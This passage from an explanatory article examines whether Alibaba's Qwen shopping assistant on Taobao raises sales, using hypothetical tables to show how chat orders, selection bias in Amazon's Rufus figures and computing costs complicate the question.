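Most of the AI figures Alibaba published during the festival were about AI products. AI toys passed 100 million yuan in sales on its platforms within a year of becoming a category. Sales of companion robots rose nearly fivefold in the second half of October, though Alibaba didn't say how many it sold. The livestreamer Austin Li sold 100,000 monthly subscriptions to QwenWork, Alibaba's AI agent for office work, in half an hour. A shopper can buy a companion robot through the ordinary search box, so these figures don't measure what the assistant sold.

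Alibaba didn't publish a sales total for the festival. Tmall stopped publishing one in 2022, so the omission has nothing to do with the assistant. That year, Tmall said only that sales were level with the previous year's 540.3 billion yuan.

Alibaba (2026) reported "a notable increase in general knowledge-related queries" in its results of 19 November, but didn't say how large the increase was. These queries are presumably questions like the one from the parent whose daughter won't brush her teeth. Inside Retail called the commercial payoff "a claim rather than a result" and pointed out that Alibaba had still not disclosed sales or conversion figures for AI shopping.

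The missing figures include how many people use the assistant in Taobao, how many orders they place through it, and how many of the goods they return. After the Spring Festival, the public learned that people had placed nearly 200 million orders through the Qwen app, but no comparable count for Taobao goods has followed. That is weak evidence that the Taobao number was less impressive, though companies also have good reasons to keep such figures from competitors.

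### Orders that move from search to chat

Even if Alibaba published the number of orders placed by chat, that number wouldn't show how much the assistant added to sales, because many of those shoppers would have bought the same thing through search.

Suppose Taobao randomly chooses two groups of 10,000 people who want a rice cooker, and only one group can use the assistant. These numbers are invented:

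| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders through search | 500 | 440 |
| Orders through chat | 0 | 80 |
| All orders | 500 | 520 |
| Returned | 60 | 75 |
| Kept | 440 | 445 |

The assistant added 20 orders, an increase of 4%, or five orders after returns. Another 60 only moved from search to chat, so a press release could truthfully announce that the assistant handled 80 orders, or 15% of the total.

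The second group's total orders went up, but its search orders fell by 12%. Looking at search orders alone would mislead in the other direction, and the drop might look very bad to the team that runs the search engine.

Some of the 20 extra orders may also have replaced purchases from other retailers or in later months. If ten of these people would otherwise have bought the rice cooker from JD.com, Alibaba gained ten orders, but those orders didn't add to China's total sales. Others might have bought one in December anyway. To check for delayed effects like this, Alibaba would have to keep the two groups separate for some months after the festival and see whether the group with the assistant bought less.

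With 10,000 people in each group, as in this example, a difference between 500 and 520 orders could easily be chance. Alibaba would need about 190,000 people in each group for a good chance of detecting an effect of this size. Groups that large wouldn't be difficult to arrange, since Alibaba tested the TSGR retrieval model on 1% of Taobao's search traffic.

Taking the assistant away from people who already use it might annoy them, so Alibaba could instead invite a random half of shoppers to try it. Suppose 12% of invited shoppers use the assistant, compared with 4% of the others, and invited shoppers place 508 orders per 10,000 people, compared with 500 for the others. Then the invitation produced 800 extra users and eight extra orders per 10,000 people, or one extra order per 100 extra users. This works only if the invitation doesn't affect orders in some other way, for example by reminding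 people that a sale is on.

### Why Rufus users buy more

Amazon has said that shoppers who use its assistant, Rufus, are 60% more likely to complete a purchase. The difference may reflect selection bias rather than Rufus's effect on sales, because shoppers who choose to use it may already have been more likely to buy.

It can produce the whole effect. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 shoppers, 250 have decided to buy something and 750 are only looking around. Whether or not they use the assistant, 40% of the first group and 10% of the second end up buying.

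| | Decided to buy | Looking around | Purchases | Share who buy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used the assistant | 100 | 100 | 50 | 25.0% |
| Didn't use it | 150 | 650 | 125 | 15.6% |

Users of the assistant are exactly 60% more likely to buy, but it hasn't changed anyone's mind. People who have already decided to buy something have more reason to use the assistant, for example to ask which washing machine is quiet.

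The bias can also make an assistant look less effective than it is, if the people who turn to it are mostly undecided and are compared with everyone else. Amazon's figure could therefore reflect a large effect, a small one or none.

A 60% higher purchase rate for visits with Rufus is also compatible with the complaint, reported by KrASIA, that few conversations with Rufus lead to a purchase. If 5% of ordinary visits end in a purchase, a rate 60% higher is 8%, so 92% of visits with Rufus still end without one.

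### Randomised tests of AI in online shops

Randomised tests avoid this problem, and researchers have run some on AI in online retail. In *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025), Fang, Yuan, Zhang, Donati and Sarvary describe experiments involving millions of shoppers and products on a large cross-border retail platform. Over six months in 2023 and 2024, the platform added generative AI to seven parts of its service, such as the chatbot that answers questions before a purchase, and withheld each addition from a control group.

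The effect on sales ranged from zero to a 16.3% increase, which came from the chatbot. Sales rose mainly because a larger share of visitors bought something. Returns didn't rise, as they probably would have if the AI had talked people into bad purchases, and customer ratings didn't get worse.

This is much better evidence than Amazon's comparison, and it makes it quite believable that an assistant can add sales. But Fang and colleagues found that the size of the gain depended on how much the AI improved on what the platform had before. Without AI, a shopper who writes to a foreign seller may wait hours for an answer. On Taobao, sellers already had chatbots and the search engine could already handle full sentences, so the new assistant had less room to improve things.

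Less experienced shoppers gained more in the experiments, and many people in China have used Taobao for years, so they may gain less from the assistant. But the models of 2026 are far better than those of 2023, and the Qwen Shopping Assistant searches, compares and places orders as well as answering questions. Nobody can tell from the outside which of these differences has the stronger effect.

Even a large effect on the assistant's users would be hard to see in the festival totals. If shoppers responsible for 5% of sales used the assistant and bought 16.3% more as a result, total sales would rise by about 0.8%. If they bought 2% more, total sales would rise by 0.1%. Syntun's estimates cover the whole market, so they can't show a change of either size on one company's platforms.

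### What the answers cost

Extra sales also have to cover the cost of computing. The division that contains the Qwen app lost 10.5 billion yuan in the September quarter, before interest, tax and certain other items, up from 3.4 billion a year earlier but down from 13.9 billion in the June quarter. Alibaba attributed the year-on-year increase to more investment in AI and the rising cost of running the app's models, according to Exame's *A Alibaba descobriu onde a IA dá dinheiro* (2026).

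Alibaba doesn't publish separate results for the app or its shopping functions, and the division also develops the Qwen models and QwenWork. Alibaba earns about 3.5 yuan in seller fees for every 100 yuan of goods sold. To cover each billion yuan it costs in a quarter, shopping by chat would need to add roughly 28 billion yuan in sales, a little over 1% of what Taobao and Tmall sell in that time. It would need to add more if it also reduced advertising.

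A 1% increase in sales is possible. TSGR raised sales by more than that in its A/B test, but with a small, fast model. A conversation with the assistant takes a larger model, several searches and many more words, so the assistant has to raise sales considerably more than an improvement to the ordinary search engine would to be worth the same to Alibaba.
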